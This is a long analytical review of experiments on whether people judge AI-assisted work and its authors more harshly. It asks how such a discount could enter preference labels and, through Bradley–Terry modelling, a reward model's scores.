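The workers seem to have worried less about looking lazy than about looking unable to think for themselves. When they knew that an evaluator would see their AI use, they switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog also let them choose which strength their public feedback should mention. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average. Effort was still the most popular choice, but a smaller share chose it.

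According to *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, findings are mixed on whether AI users seem less competent. The results for digital tasks suggest that this may depend on whether observers see AI as the right tool for the job.

People can also object to AI use because it seems uncaring. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This was true even when they finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. People were far less critical of using AI to write code or organise a schedule. Effort alone doesn't explain that difference, since AI also saves effort on code.

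*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. A supervisor who distrusts a report is worried that it might be wrong, which is a judgment about its quality. The gap in trust is larger than most of the pay cuts, so a manager who cuts an AI user's bonus could easily be acting on distrust, unless the experiment rules that out.

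### The worker and the work

These experiments leave little doubt that people think less of workers who use AI, and often pay them less. Most of the designs can't show whether knowing about AI use also makes the work itself seem worse. Participants in Studies 3 and 4 were told that the work was good, and the punishment experiment included only perfect scores. Both are sensible ways to rule out quality as a motive, but they also prevent the experiments from measuring any change in how good the work seems.

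An experiment in the working paper *Research* (2025) comes closer, because its participants could see the work. In it, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But a reviewer could rate the engineer's competence low and still think the code was good.

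There is some evidence that people can think less of an author without thinking less of the text. In one of the experiments in *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice*, participants read advice on a personal goal, such as saving money or exercising more. They rated the author's competence at 5.24 on average if they knew that it was an AI, and at 5.67 if they didn't, but they did not devalue the advice. The author was an AI system and not a worker using one, so nobody had lost credit for taking a shortcut.

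An employer could make the same separation. None of the nine scenario studies by Kim and colleagues asked participants which of two ads they would rather run, so someone who offered the designer $33 instead of $47 might still have chosen the AI-assisted ad.

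## How rating a response differs from paying a worker

Preference labelling is much more like choosing which ad to run than deciding what to pay its designer, because a rater picks a text and the choice doesn't affect anyone's wages. Labelling differs from the pay experiments in several other ways, some of which should shrink a credit discount more than others.

### From a shared bonus to a preference label

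In the pay research, Study 10 by Kim and colleagues most resembles preference labeling, because managers compared finished pieces of work. Workers had written short social media posts promoting a fictional coffee maker. The researchers picked four posts of similar length and quality, two written with ChatGPT and two without, and attached AI labels to two at random. Each manager read all four and divided a $1 bonus among the writers. Thirty other people rated how curious each post would make readers about the product. After adjusting for those ratings, the researchers found that writers whose posts had an AI label received about 15 cents less.

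To turn this into an annotation task, they would have to make six changes:

1. Managers pick the better of two posts instead of dividing money among four writers.
2. The choice has no effect on any writer's income.
3. Language models write the posts, so there is no writer to credit.
4. The separate labels ("used an AI tool", "did not use an AI tool") go. The instructions describe both posts as AI responses, or give no source at all.
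5. Written criteria such as accuracy and clarity replace the manager's own idea of what earns a bonus.
6. Managers pass a test first, and then judge hundreds of pairs.

The first change alone would be informative. These managers had the posts in front of them, so asking which they would rather publish would have shown whether the AI label lowered their opinion of the posts or only of the person who wrote them.

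### Whether anyone gains or loses

A rater who rejects a chatbot's answer takes nothing from anyone, whereas a manager who cuts a bonus takes money from a worker. The rater therefore has one less way to act on a judgement about what someone deserves. The people who gave up their own money to reduce the bonuses of workers who used AI to count emojis would have had no bonuses to reduce if they had been rating a chatbot's answers.

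Still, people make such judgements even when nothing depends on them. Participants in the scenario studies cut imaginary pay, and readers of the story about Robin gave less credit on a scale that had no consequences. The lack of stakes should weaken the discount, but there is no good reason to expect it to disappear.

A rater who picks the worse response out of disapproval risks losing work if the firm checks labels against agreed answers. That should discourage a credit discount, but it does little about quality inference, because a rater who sincerely expects AI text to contain mistakes will think marking it down is the safe choice.

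### What raters know about the source

Published instructions often tell raters that everything they will see came from AI. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee asked 20 people on the survey site Prolific to judge answers to 50 prompts each, in a task called "Compare AI responses and choose the best and worst". In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read that they would see "two AI-generated answers (A and B)". The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describe "model-generated responses" and hide only which model wrote each one. These three projects collected judgements to evaluate models or check other labels, but Wang and colleagues told raters the same thing when collecting data to train reward models.

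OpenAI's 2022 instructions were vaguer about where the text came from. The excerpt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* refers to "several text outputs, intended to help the user", although the instructions for a separate test of toxic language mention "our AI models".

Telling raters that both responses came from AI should remove most of a credit discount from the labels, even if it doesn't change how raters feel about AI. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the Bradley–Terry model with scores that depend on the rater's state of mind, and the same approach works for the rater's beliefs about authorship. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the scores the two responses would get without any discount, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the amounts the rater takes off for AI involvement. Then

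$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - d_A) - (q_B - d_B)]}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - q_B) - (d_A - d_B)]}}$$

Only the difference between the deductions affects which response the rater picks, so equal deductions cancel whatever their size. If the responses are equally good and the rater takes 0.4 off A alone, the rater picks A 40% of the time instead of 50%. If the rater takes 0.4 off A and 0.3 off B, perhaps because A seems more machine-made, the rater picks A 47.5% of the time.

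A penalty applied equally to everyone still lowers pay, because pay is an absolute amount. An employer who pays every designer $33 instead of $47 is penalising AI use even if all of them use it. But if a rater has an equally low opinion of all AI text, that opinion doesn't affect comparisons between AI texts.

Scores for single responses would show it, though. Wang and colleagues had raters score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 before stating a preference, and told them to base the strength of the preference on the gap between the two scores. A rater who takes a point off everything turns a 4 and a 3 into a 3 and a 2, so the gap is still 1. The exception is at the bottom of the scale, where a 2 and a 1 would both become 1 and the difference between them would be lost.

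The penalty also cancels only if raters subtract a fixed amount. If they instead cut every score by 30%, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.7, and the better response still wins most of the time, but 67% instead of 73%.

Dislike of a style also doesn't cancel out, because a rater who knows that both answers came from AI can still reject the one with the flattering opening.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used mixed pairs, in which the deductions may not cancel. The researchers showed 100 university students one AI answer and one real user's answer from a question-and-answer site, without saying which was which. On the same page, they asked which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which the student would prefer to like or endorse. They told the students to treat these as separate judgements, but anyone who has just decided that an answer came from a machine has authorship in mind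 when choosing a favourite. The design is useful for studying how the two judgements are linked, but it is a poor model of ordinary labelling, where nobody asks raters to guess who wrote an answer.

### What the question is about

In their credit questions, Kim and colleagues asked what a designer deserved, whereas raters following labelling instructions judge what a reader would want. For borderline cases, OpenAI told its contractors to consider which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" helping them with the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports by AI systems and had to pick the one that better met the need expressed in the request.

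People who imagine receiving an answer have little reason to care how hard it was to produce, so asking them how useful it is should considerably weaken a credit discount. The experiment on advice about personal goals supports this, since participants thought the AI author was less competent but didn't value its advice less. The Queneau experiment is a reason for caution, though, because swapping the authorship labels changed many people's choices even when the question was about literary style.

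Some questions make it easier than others for raters to consider how much credit the author deserves. People who "like or endorse" an answer on a website are partly showing approval of whoever posted it, so the students in *Too Good to Be Real?* could reasonably have taken effort into account. Wang and colleagues defined overall helpfulness to include "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet", so a rater who feels that AI-assisted work is worth less could easily treat that feeling as one such consideration.

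Asking raters about quality doesn't stop them from inferring it from other cues. It may even encourage this, because raters who can't check the facts have to rely on such cues.

### Whether a deduction breaks the rules

In Study 8, the part of the cut that the researchers attributed to credit fell from about $27 to about $17 when a contract promised the full bonus. If that uncertain estimate is right, more than half of the effect remained despite the contract.

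Labelling instructions can also make a deduction illegitimate by specifying what counts. The guidelines in the research-report project list seven biases to avoid, including favouring longer reports, heavier formatting and more citations. The researchers also removed the names of the AI systems so that raters could not recognise a favourite. The list doesn't include deductions for AI use, but it hardly needs to, because both reports are written by AI. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, raters had to ignore formatting marks such as asterisks. Hahm and colleagues asked their raters to "judge each response on its own merit", but only to warn them against letting the order of the answers influence them.

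Instructions like these should weaken a discount in mixed pairs, mainly among raters who know they are applying one. They can't do much about a rater who sincerely finds the AI-assisted answer shallower after learning where it came from. Study 8 is also an imperfect guide to their effect, because its contract protected a worker's claim to money and no particular person has a similar stake in labelling instructions.

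Many projects make raters explain their ratings. Wang and colleagues required a reason of 10 to 50 words for each preference, and the research-report project required one to three sentences, which it used for checking, not training. "This one used AI" would look odd as a reason in either project. But a rater who dislikes a response can nearly always find something else wrong with it, so a respectable reason doesn't prove that the rater didn't apply the discount.

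The criteria can also change within a project. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who suspects AI text of containing errors would have more reason to mark it down in the final evaluations.

### Side by side or one at a time

The difference between Studies 10 and 11 suggests that the discount is somewhat larger when managers compare posts. Study 11 used the same four posts as Study 10, but each manager saw only one and chose a bonus of up to $5. Splitting a dollar in proportion to the average bonuses in Study 11 would give 41 cents to work with an AI label and 59 cents to work without one. In Study 10, the actual split was 35 cents and 65 cents.

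However, the studies differed in their labels as well as in the number of posts. In Study 10, the labels stated that some workers had not used AI. In Study 11, the managers of unlabelled workers read nothing about AI, so some may have assumed that their worker used it. The clearer labels, rather than the comparison, could explain the extra gap.

Preference labels always involve comparison, so if the effect is real, it should strengthen a discount when only one of the two responses came from AI. It shouldn't matter when both did, because raters then have no difference in authorship to notice.

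Whether raters can record ties also affects how much influence a small discount has. OpenAI encouraged contractors to record a tie when two outputs seemed about equally good, and left ties out of the reward model's training. A rater with a slight distaste for AI help could therefore record a tie without affecting the reward model. The research-report project banned ties for individual raters because ties had piled up on borderline pairs in pilot studies. When raters must choose, even a slight distaste can decide between two equally good responses, and that choice counts as a full vote.

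### Training, checks and repetition

Most of the pay studies asked untrained people to make a single decision, but raters often have to qualify first. In the research-report project, they judged 20 practice pairs and had to agree with the researchers' answers on at least 80%. After that, 5% of the pairs in each batch had known answers, and the project paused and retrained anyone who fell below 80% on them. The guidelines encouraged raters to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and limited them to 30 pairs a day.

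These checks should catch a rater who marks down AI-assisted work when others don't, but not a bias that all the raters share. If the researchers who wrote the answer key have the same bias, newcomers will learn it in the practice round.

Filtering out disagreement can even make a discount look stronger. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Suppose five raters compare two equally good responses, one human and one AI. Three slightly prefer the human response because of a discount, and two slightly prefer the AI response for some other reason. The average of all five ratings would round to a tie, which the researchers would leave out of training. Keeping only the three that agree most would produce a unanimous preference for the human response.

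In less careful projects, low pay can push raters to rush. The Mechanical Turk workers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* earned one cent per comparison. To make $7.25 an hour, they would have had to judge a pair every five seconds. At that speed, a rater can do little more than react to surface features, including any that suggest AI use.

Nobody seems to have tested how repetition affects a credit discount. Each rater in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* made 450 assessments, enough to become familiar with AI writing or bored by it. Familiarity might reduce the discount, since regular users of language models increased their punishment of the emoji counters less steeply. Boredom might increase it by making raters rely on quick cues. Not all raters find the work repetitive, though. When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, 6 of the 19 who replied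 called the task repetitive and 7 disagreed.

### When reviewers can reject a person's work

Labelling firms also pay people to write, which largely removes the distinction between rating and paying. Contractors write prompts and example answers for a language model to imitate, and other contractors may review their work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with over 50 contractors for the labelling platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. In a 2025 Glassdoor post, *Not a reliable income source*, an anonymous worker describes starting at Outlier as an "attempter" and becoming a reviewer after enough hours. If that is typical, many reviewers have done the writing job themselves.

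Reviewers have reason to be suspicious. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that crowd workers often use language models and that this can make their output more alike. Firms have responded with strict rules:

- Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require contractors to complete tasks without help from other people, bots or outside tools, unless an administrator specifically requires it. Breaking the rules can lead to removal from tasks or a disabled account.
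- Under Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy*, the company suspends payment as soon as it believes that a contractor used a language model. If it concludes that they did, it rejects the work and pays nothing for the time spent. Contractors must keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days, and may get a chance to show that they did the work themselves.
- iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* threatens removal from a project for plagiarism or use of language models found during selection, with a right of appeal.
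- Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* allows contractors to correct their grammar and lightly adjust their phrasing with AI. But Mercor's *LLM Usage* forbids them to use it to evaluate a model's responses or to write their justifications, because the aim is "to assess your own reasoning".

Unlike ordinary labelling, this work involves a person to credit or blame, the reviewer may suspect AI use, and rejection can cost that person money. If credit discounts occur anywhere in the production of training data, they are likely to occur here.

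A penalty for lack of credit is also hard to identify here. A contractor who used AI after agreeing not to has broken the terms and may not be entitled to the money. A reviewer can reject the answer for that reason without any view about effort. The ban also has a practical purpose, since a firm that sells human-written examples hasn't delivered them if a chatbot wrote the text. iMerit lists accuracy and quality first among its reasons for the ban. Outlier bars help from other people as well as from machines, whereas participants in Study 9 offered more money when another designer helped.

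A firm could rate a text highly and still punish the person who submitted it. In Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), for example, an anonymous Outlier contractor describes getting 5 out of 5 in a quality review and then losing the account over alleged violations that included unauthorised automation. This is one unverified complaint, so it proves little about Outlier.

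Mercor's partial ban makes a credit discount easier to spot. Suppose a contractor writes an answer, has a chatbot correct the grammar, and says so. The contractor has followed the rules and done the thinking. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the answer but still scores it lower for the chatbot's help, neither the policy nor the quality of the text justifies the lower score.

Rejections affect a language model differently from preference labels. A rejected example drops out of the collection that the model learns to imitate, and it doesn't train a reward model unless the firm also saves it as the losing side of a comparison. If reviewers judge by style, the remaining examples will contain less writing that resembles a chatbot's, and some of what they reject will be the work of people who naturally write that way.

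## Experiments that change only the authorship label

A reviewer who rejects a contractor's answer may be objecting to the contractor or to the text, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can separate the two by showing several groups of people the same texts and changing only the stated author. Of the available human evidence, these experiments come closest to preference labeling, especially when people choose between two texts.

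The fullest version of the design has three groups, all comparing the same human text with the same AI text. The first group sees no labels, which gives a baseline. The second sees true labels. The third sees swapped labels, with the AI text labeled as human and the human text labeled as AI. Because the texts are the same, any difference in choices between the second and third groups must come from the labels.

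### Choosing between Queneau and GPT-4

Haverals and Martin used all three groups. Their human texts were 30 versions from the English translation of Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. The 30 included a sonnet, a dream and a telling in Cockney dialect. The researchers gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a brief instruction to rewrite it in each style.

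Each of the 556 participants compared five pairs under a single labelling condition, each time choosing the better match for a named style. This produced 2,780 choices.

Without labels, participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, a small but significant preference. They chose it 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels, a difference of about one choice in seven.

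The result converts easily to log-odds. Let $q$ be GPT-4's lead over Queneau without labels, and let $L$ be the amount a passage loses when its label says AI instead of human. GPT-4's lead is then $q - L$ with true labels and $q + L$ with swapped ones. The two leads differ by $2L$, because a swap changes both labels, so halving the gap gives the effect per label:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{0.615}{0.385} - \ln\frac{0.478}{0.522}\right] = \frac{0.47 - (-0.09)}{2} = 0.28$$

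If two passages are equally good and only one has an AI label, a loss of $L = 0.28$ means that people choose the labeled one 43% of the time instead of 50%. The published confidence interval for $L$ is 0.19 to 0.37.

The unlabelled group provides a check on this arithmetic. If labels simply add to or subtract from a passage's score, GPT-4's lead there should be halfway between its leads in the other two groups. The halfway point is 0.19 and the actual lead was 0.21, so the assumption fits the data well.

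The estimate can't show whether the AI label hurt one passage or the human label helped the other. The labels were "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", and a reader may defer to a published author without having anything against AI. Haverals and Martin later tried neutral labels, but only on language models. They also cite a 1991 experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they were attributed to a famous poet than to a computer program. That suggests the preference is older than chatbots, but those readers may also have been deferring to a well-known writer.

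Participants also chose faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds per choice compared with about 116 seconds without them. Some may have relied on the label instead of reading more closely.

One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether a passage followed the rule. The translation of Queneau never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. When the labels were true, 12 of 31 participants chose GPT-4's version. When that version was labeled as human work, 6 of 33 did. Most participants chose the passage that followed the rule under both sets of labels, and labeling GPT-4's version as human did not make them more lenient toward its errors.

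With about 30 people per group, the results for individual styles are too rough to show that labels stop mattering when there is a rule to check. The science-fiction passages had no such rule, and there too people chose GPT-4's version slightly less often when it was labelled human (54.5%) than when it was labelled AI (61.3%). The biggest shifts towards the human label, 31 to 33 percentage points, came in styles such as "Tactile" and "The rainbow".

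### Rephrasing, summarising and persuading

An earlier experiment, *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), labelled texts only as "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made 16,200 judgements comparing human texts with ones by ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Each pair contained an original Wikipedia introduction and an AI rephrasing, two summaries of a news article, or two paragraphs arguing for the same position. The workers answered questions such as which paragraph was more readable or which summary gave the most relevant information clearly.

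The table shows how often people chose the AI text in both experiments, with the effect per label calculated in the same way.

| Study and task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect per label (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
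| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.7 is large. If two texts are equally good, people choose the one with the AI label only a third of the time. The labels didn't name any writers, so admiration for a particular writer can't explain the effect.

For the three practical tasks, workers in the "No labels" group had to guess which text was human-written before they chose between the texts. They therefore already had authorship in mind, so the comparison was not blind in the ordinary sense. This doesn't affect the last column, which uses only the groups that saw labels.

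It isn't clear why the effect was more than twice as large as in the Queneau experiment. The tasks, the participants and the wording of the labels all differed. The workers may have had less reason to read closely. The rephrasing task paid $0.42 and typically took about three minutes, and two paragraphs with the same content can be hard to tell apart. A hurried worker could easily use the label to decide. Showing two opposite labels side by side also makes it fairly obvious what the researchers are interested in, so some workers may have given the answer they thought was expected.

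Zhu and colleagues considered whether workers were worried about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make. They thought this unlikely for rephrasing and summarising, and found no hallucinations in the outputs they checked. But the workers didn't know that, and raters who infer quality from a label rely on what they expect. A better argument against this explanation is that the rephrasing question was only about readability. A false date doesn't make a paragraph harder to read, yet the label still had an effect of 0.69. Workers could also have expected AI prose to be stiff, but they had both paragraphs in front of them and could judge that for themselves.

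### Labels that mention AI help

In both of those experiments, AI wrote the AI text on its own. The pay studies concern people who use AI, and fewer label experiments cover that case. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set that does, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants.

Each participant read and rated only one poem or story. ChatGPT had written almost all of the texts. Some participants learned this, while others read that the author was a person, usually a participant in an earlier study. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, reports that ratings were 6.2% lower on average when people knew about the AI.

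The researchers tried many ways to reduce the penalty, but none worked reliably. They varied the narrator and the characters, described what AI can do, and gave the AI a name and a personality. In an attempt particularly relevant to preference labelling, about 3,600 people read a story and judged either its artistry or its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered the story's appeal about as much in both cases. Written criteria may therefore protect ratings from the label's effect less than one might hope, at least for fiction.

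Two of the experiments added a third description, in which a person had written the story using an AI model. Adding a person did not reduce the penalty for AI authorship. In the larger experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories that human writers had published between 2018 and 2022. Compared with a human label, the AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.393 points and the label describing AI help lowered it by 0.390. Since humans wrote all the stories, the penalty isn't just a reaction to weak AI prose that readers notice once they see the label.

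If readers were dividing credit between the person and the AI, they should have penalized work by a person who used AI less than work by AI alone. The penalties were identical, but this is only weak evidence against that idea because the description didn't explain what the AI had done. Readers may have imagined someone typing a request and pasting in the result.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, did specify what the AI had done. They had 407 people each write a short essay or story. Some worked alone, some wrote a draft and had ChatGPT polish it, and some had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six pieces from one to five stars and said whether they would shortlist the writer for a bonus. About half of these raters knew how each piece was written.

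Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they knew that ChatGPT had written the draft. When they knew that it had only polished the text, they rated stories lower, but the effect on essays was not significant. Raters who knew that a writer had worked alone gave about the same ratings as raters who weren't told how the text was written.

The credit explanation predicts this pattern for essays, but so does the quality-inference explanation, because a rater who distrusts ChatGPT has more to worry about when it supplied the argument than when it fixed the grammar. The bonus question also makes the result harder to interpret. Raters answered it right after each of their six star ratings, so they had good reason to think about what the writer deserved while rating the text.

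The penalty also varied between raters. Those confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off essays that ChatGPT had drafted, and those with little experience of ChatGPT took off 0.39. For most qualities, such as organisation and originality, raters disagreed more about the same AI-drafted essay when they knew how it had been written. In a preference dataset, this penalty would appear partly as noise between raters and partly as a consistent bias against AI-assisted work.

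Li and colleagues also ranked the pieces by average rating. When raters knew how the essays were produced, AI-drafted essays made up a significantly smaller share of the top 10% and the top 20%. The ranking of stories hardly changed. Ranking the pieces comes close to a comparison between pieces produced in different ways, but no informed rater made that comparison, because each saw six pieces produced in the same way.

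News readers reacted much less. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article. Some also saw a note that AI tools had helped create it. Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. The note lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount, but by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The author's apparent race and gender made no significant difference.

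About a fifth of participants misremembered whether there had been a note about AI, so the effect may be somewhat larger among people who noticed it, though probably still small.

### Readers who preferred AI-edited abstracts

Some audiences don't object to AI help. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) recruited 69 readers who had some background in machine learning or computer science and had all used language models. They read research-paper abstracts in three versions: the original written by the researchers, the original edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the text of the paper. Some readers were told which version they were reading, and the others had to guess.

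Readers who knew the source gave higher ratings, even to abstracts that a model had written entirely. The table shows the average ratings for trust and clarity on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Trust, source guessed | Trust, source known | Clarity, source guessed | Clarity, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
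| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers then saw all three versions of an abstract together and picked a favourite. Those who knew the sources chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who didn't know showed no significant preference. This is the strongest evidence in this literature against the idea that raters generally mark down AI-assisted work, because readers who knew that a person had used AI on one of the finished texts chose that one most often.

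The higher ratings are weaker evidence than the choices. Ratings of human-written abstracts also rose, so the readers weren't simply rewarding AI involvement. The comparison group was also unusual because its members had to guess at AI use. Their comments show that they looked for signs of AI, and some mistook clumsy human phrases for it. That suspicion may have lowered all their ratings. A group that had heard nothing about AI might have rated the abstracts as highly as the informed readers did.

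A general rise would cancel out in a comparison, so only differences between the versions' gains matter. When readers knew the source, trust rose by 0.40 for human-written abstracts, 0.55 for AI-edited ones and 0.03 for AI-written ones. Relative to human work, then, knowing the true source helped the AI-edited abstracts a little and hurt the AI-written ones. AI-written abstracts gained less than human-written ones on all five qualities that readers rated. With so few readers, these differences are very uncertain, but they suggest that even this sympathetic audience may have held full AI authorship against a text.

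The favourable result for editing fits Li and colleagues' finding that polishing didn't significantly lower the ratings of essays. In both cases a person had supplied the content and the text served a practical purpose. Akpinar and colleagues' readers gave reasons consistent with this. Some praised the edited versions for being clearer without losing the researchers' meaning, and they wanted numbers and results from every version. These readers were machine-learning specialists, who aren't typical of the public but may resemble the expert raters on some labelling projects more than Mechanical Turk workers do.

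### Authenticity, effort and credit

These experiments show that an authorship label can change how people judge a text, and sometimes which of two texts they choose. The effect is most reliable in creative writing. It is much less certain that lack of credit causes the effect, because hardly any of the researchers asked people how much credit the author deserved.

Raj and colleagues did the most to look for a cause, and they favour authenticity as the explanation. People rated stories as less authentic when they believed AI was involved. In mediation analyses, this lower perceived authenticity accounted for most or all of the drop in ratings. The result held in each experiment that measured authenticity, including the one with the prize-winning stories.

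Authenticity is a serious alternative explanation to credit because it accounts for some results that credit doesn't. Readers who want a story to come from someone's experience may be just as disappointed by an AI-assisted story as by one written entirely by AI, which would explain why the two penalties were nearly identical. It would also explain why polishing by ChatGPT lowered ratings of stories but not of essays, since few readers expect an essay on whether it is easier to stay healthy than it used to be to be personal.

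But perceived effort explained the penalty about as well in the three early experiments that measured it. Once the researchers accounted for how much effort people thought had gone into a story, the AI label no longer lowered its ratings, and in some analyses AI-labelled stories were rated higher. This gives some support to a credit discount, because effort is one of the main things people give credit for, but people also use effort as a clue to quality.

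Authenticity and effort can't each separately explain the whole effect, so the two measures must overlap, perhaps because people think authentic writing takes effort. Alternatively, people who enjoyed a story may have rated it higher on everything. As in the pay studies, mediation analysis can't establish which came first. The statistical relation between authenticity and ratings remained after accounting for the study's other measures, which suggests that the authenticity measure captures more than effort.

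Others have offered explanations without testing them. Li and colleagues suggest that raters may give less credit to writers who had ChatGPT produce the draft. They also suggest that raters may expect more of a text when they know the writer had such help, and so give the same essay a lower rating. Zhu and colleagues suspect "human ego", a reluctance to accept that AI can match people at creative and intellectual work. The larger penalties from raters who were confident in their own writing would fit that explanation, but those raters might equally have valued the effort of writing more.

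The effect sizes count somewhat against a theory based on credit. The largest shift in choices came from Zhu and colleagues' bare labels, where the AI texts had no human user who could have lost credit and the human texts had no named author. Credit could still have affected choices if workers wanted to reward an imagined human writer.

The experiment that came closest to measuring credit found that disclosing AI use had almost no effect on ratings of the work. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports ratings from the code-review study described in *Research*. On an 11-point scale, the author's competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 when the code was labeled as written with AI. Average ratings of the code itself, which was identical under both labels, differed by only 0.12 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Given the published p-value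 of 0.265, a real drop of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

When AI was involved, reviewers also estimated the author's share of the work, at 40% for a male engineer and 35% for a female one. They still rated the code about as highly as other reviewers did. The experiment on advice about personal goals had a similar result.

In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, the researchers interpret the penalty as a judgement of ability, arguing that using technology to help with a task signals that the person couldn't have done it alone. Engineers who hadn't adopted the company's AI tool took 0.90 points off the author's competence rating, while those who had adopted it made no significant deduction.

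Code may be unusually easy to judge on its merits. An engineer can read a short program and work out whether it does its job, whereas readers can easily disagree about whether a poem is moving. The reviewers also rated one piece of code at a time, so a difference too small to show up in these ratings could still have decided some choices if they had been asked to pick between two pieces.

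## How a discount would pass from labels into a reward model

If raters sometimes prefer one text to another because they discount AI-assisted work, a reward model trained on their choices could learn that discount. How much it would learn depends on which responses the raters compare and on what in the text suggests AI help.

When a rater compares responses A and B and only A seems to involve AI help, the rater's deduction doesn't cancel out. If $d$ is the amount the rater takes off A, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the scores without the deduction, the log-odds that A wins are $q_A - q_B - d$.

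The Queneau experiment suggests a value of 0.28 for $d$, which would lower A's win rate from 50% to 43% when the responses are equally good. If A is better by 1, its win rate would fall from 73% to 67%, and if A is better by 3, from 95% to 94%. The discount therefore lowers A's win rate most when the responses are close in quality.

### Why only mixed pairs can open a gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias in preference labels becomes a bias in the reward model. They studied agreement with users, dividing the possible responses to a prompt into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that correct it. They didn't study credit, but their mathematics only requires two groups of responses, so it should also apply to responses with signs of AI help ("marked" responses) and responses without them. Their experiments don't test this extrapolation.

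Their mixed-pair bias statistic measures how strongly raters favour one group over the other. For every pair with one response from each group, it takes the log-odds that the marked response wins, and then averages them, giving more weight to responses that the language model writes more often:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{marked beats unmarked})}{P(\text{unmarked beats marked})}$$

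The statistic leaves out pairs in which both responses come from the same group, because an equal discount on both cancels out. A reward model can learn whether marked responses should score lower as a group only from comparisons between marked and unmarked responses.

Shapira and colleagues then compare $B$ with the reward gap, which is one group's average score minus the other's. They prove that the two have the same sign if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the raters' choices and the reward model learns those choices perfectly. Their proof also shows that the two are equal under these conditions. For example, if marked and unmarked responses are equally good on average, and raters take 0.28 off the marked response in every mixed pair, marked responses will score 0.28 lower on average.

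Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For instance, raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The gap is then certain to have the same sign as the bias only if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If every mixed pair has a win probability between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.28 guarantees the same sign as long as the predicted probabilities are off by less than about 2.5 percentage points on average. A bias of 0.028 guarantees it only if they are off by less than a quarter of a point. Ordinary fitting errors could hide or even reverse a discount that small.

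The sign of $B$ can also differ from what a simple count of wins suggests. Suppose nine in ten marked responses win 60% of their mixed comparisons, while the other one in ten contains an obvious slip, such as leftover instructions to a chatbot, and wins one time in a thousand. Marked responses then win 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.33 because the responses with slips have large negative log-odds of winning. The reward model would score marked responses lower on average even though raters pick them more often than not.

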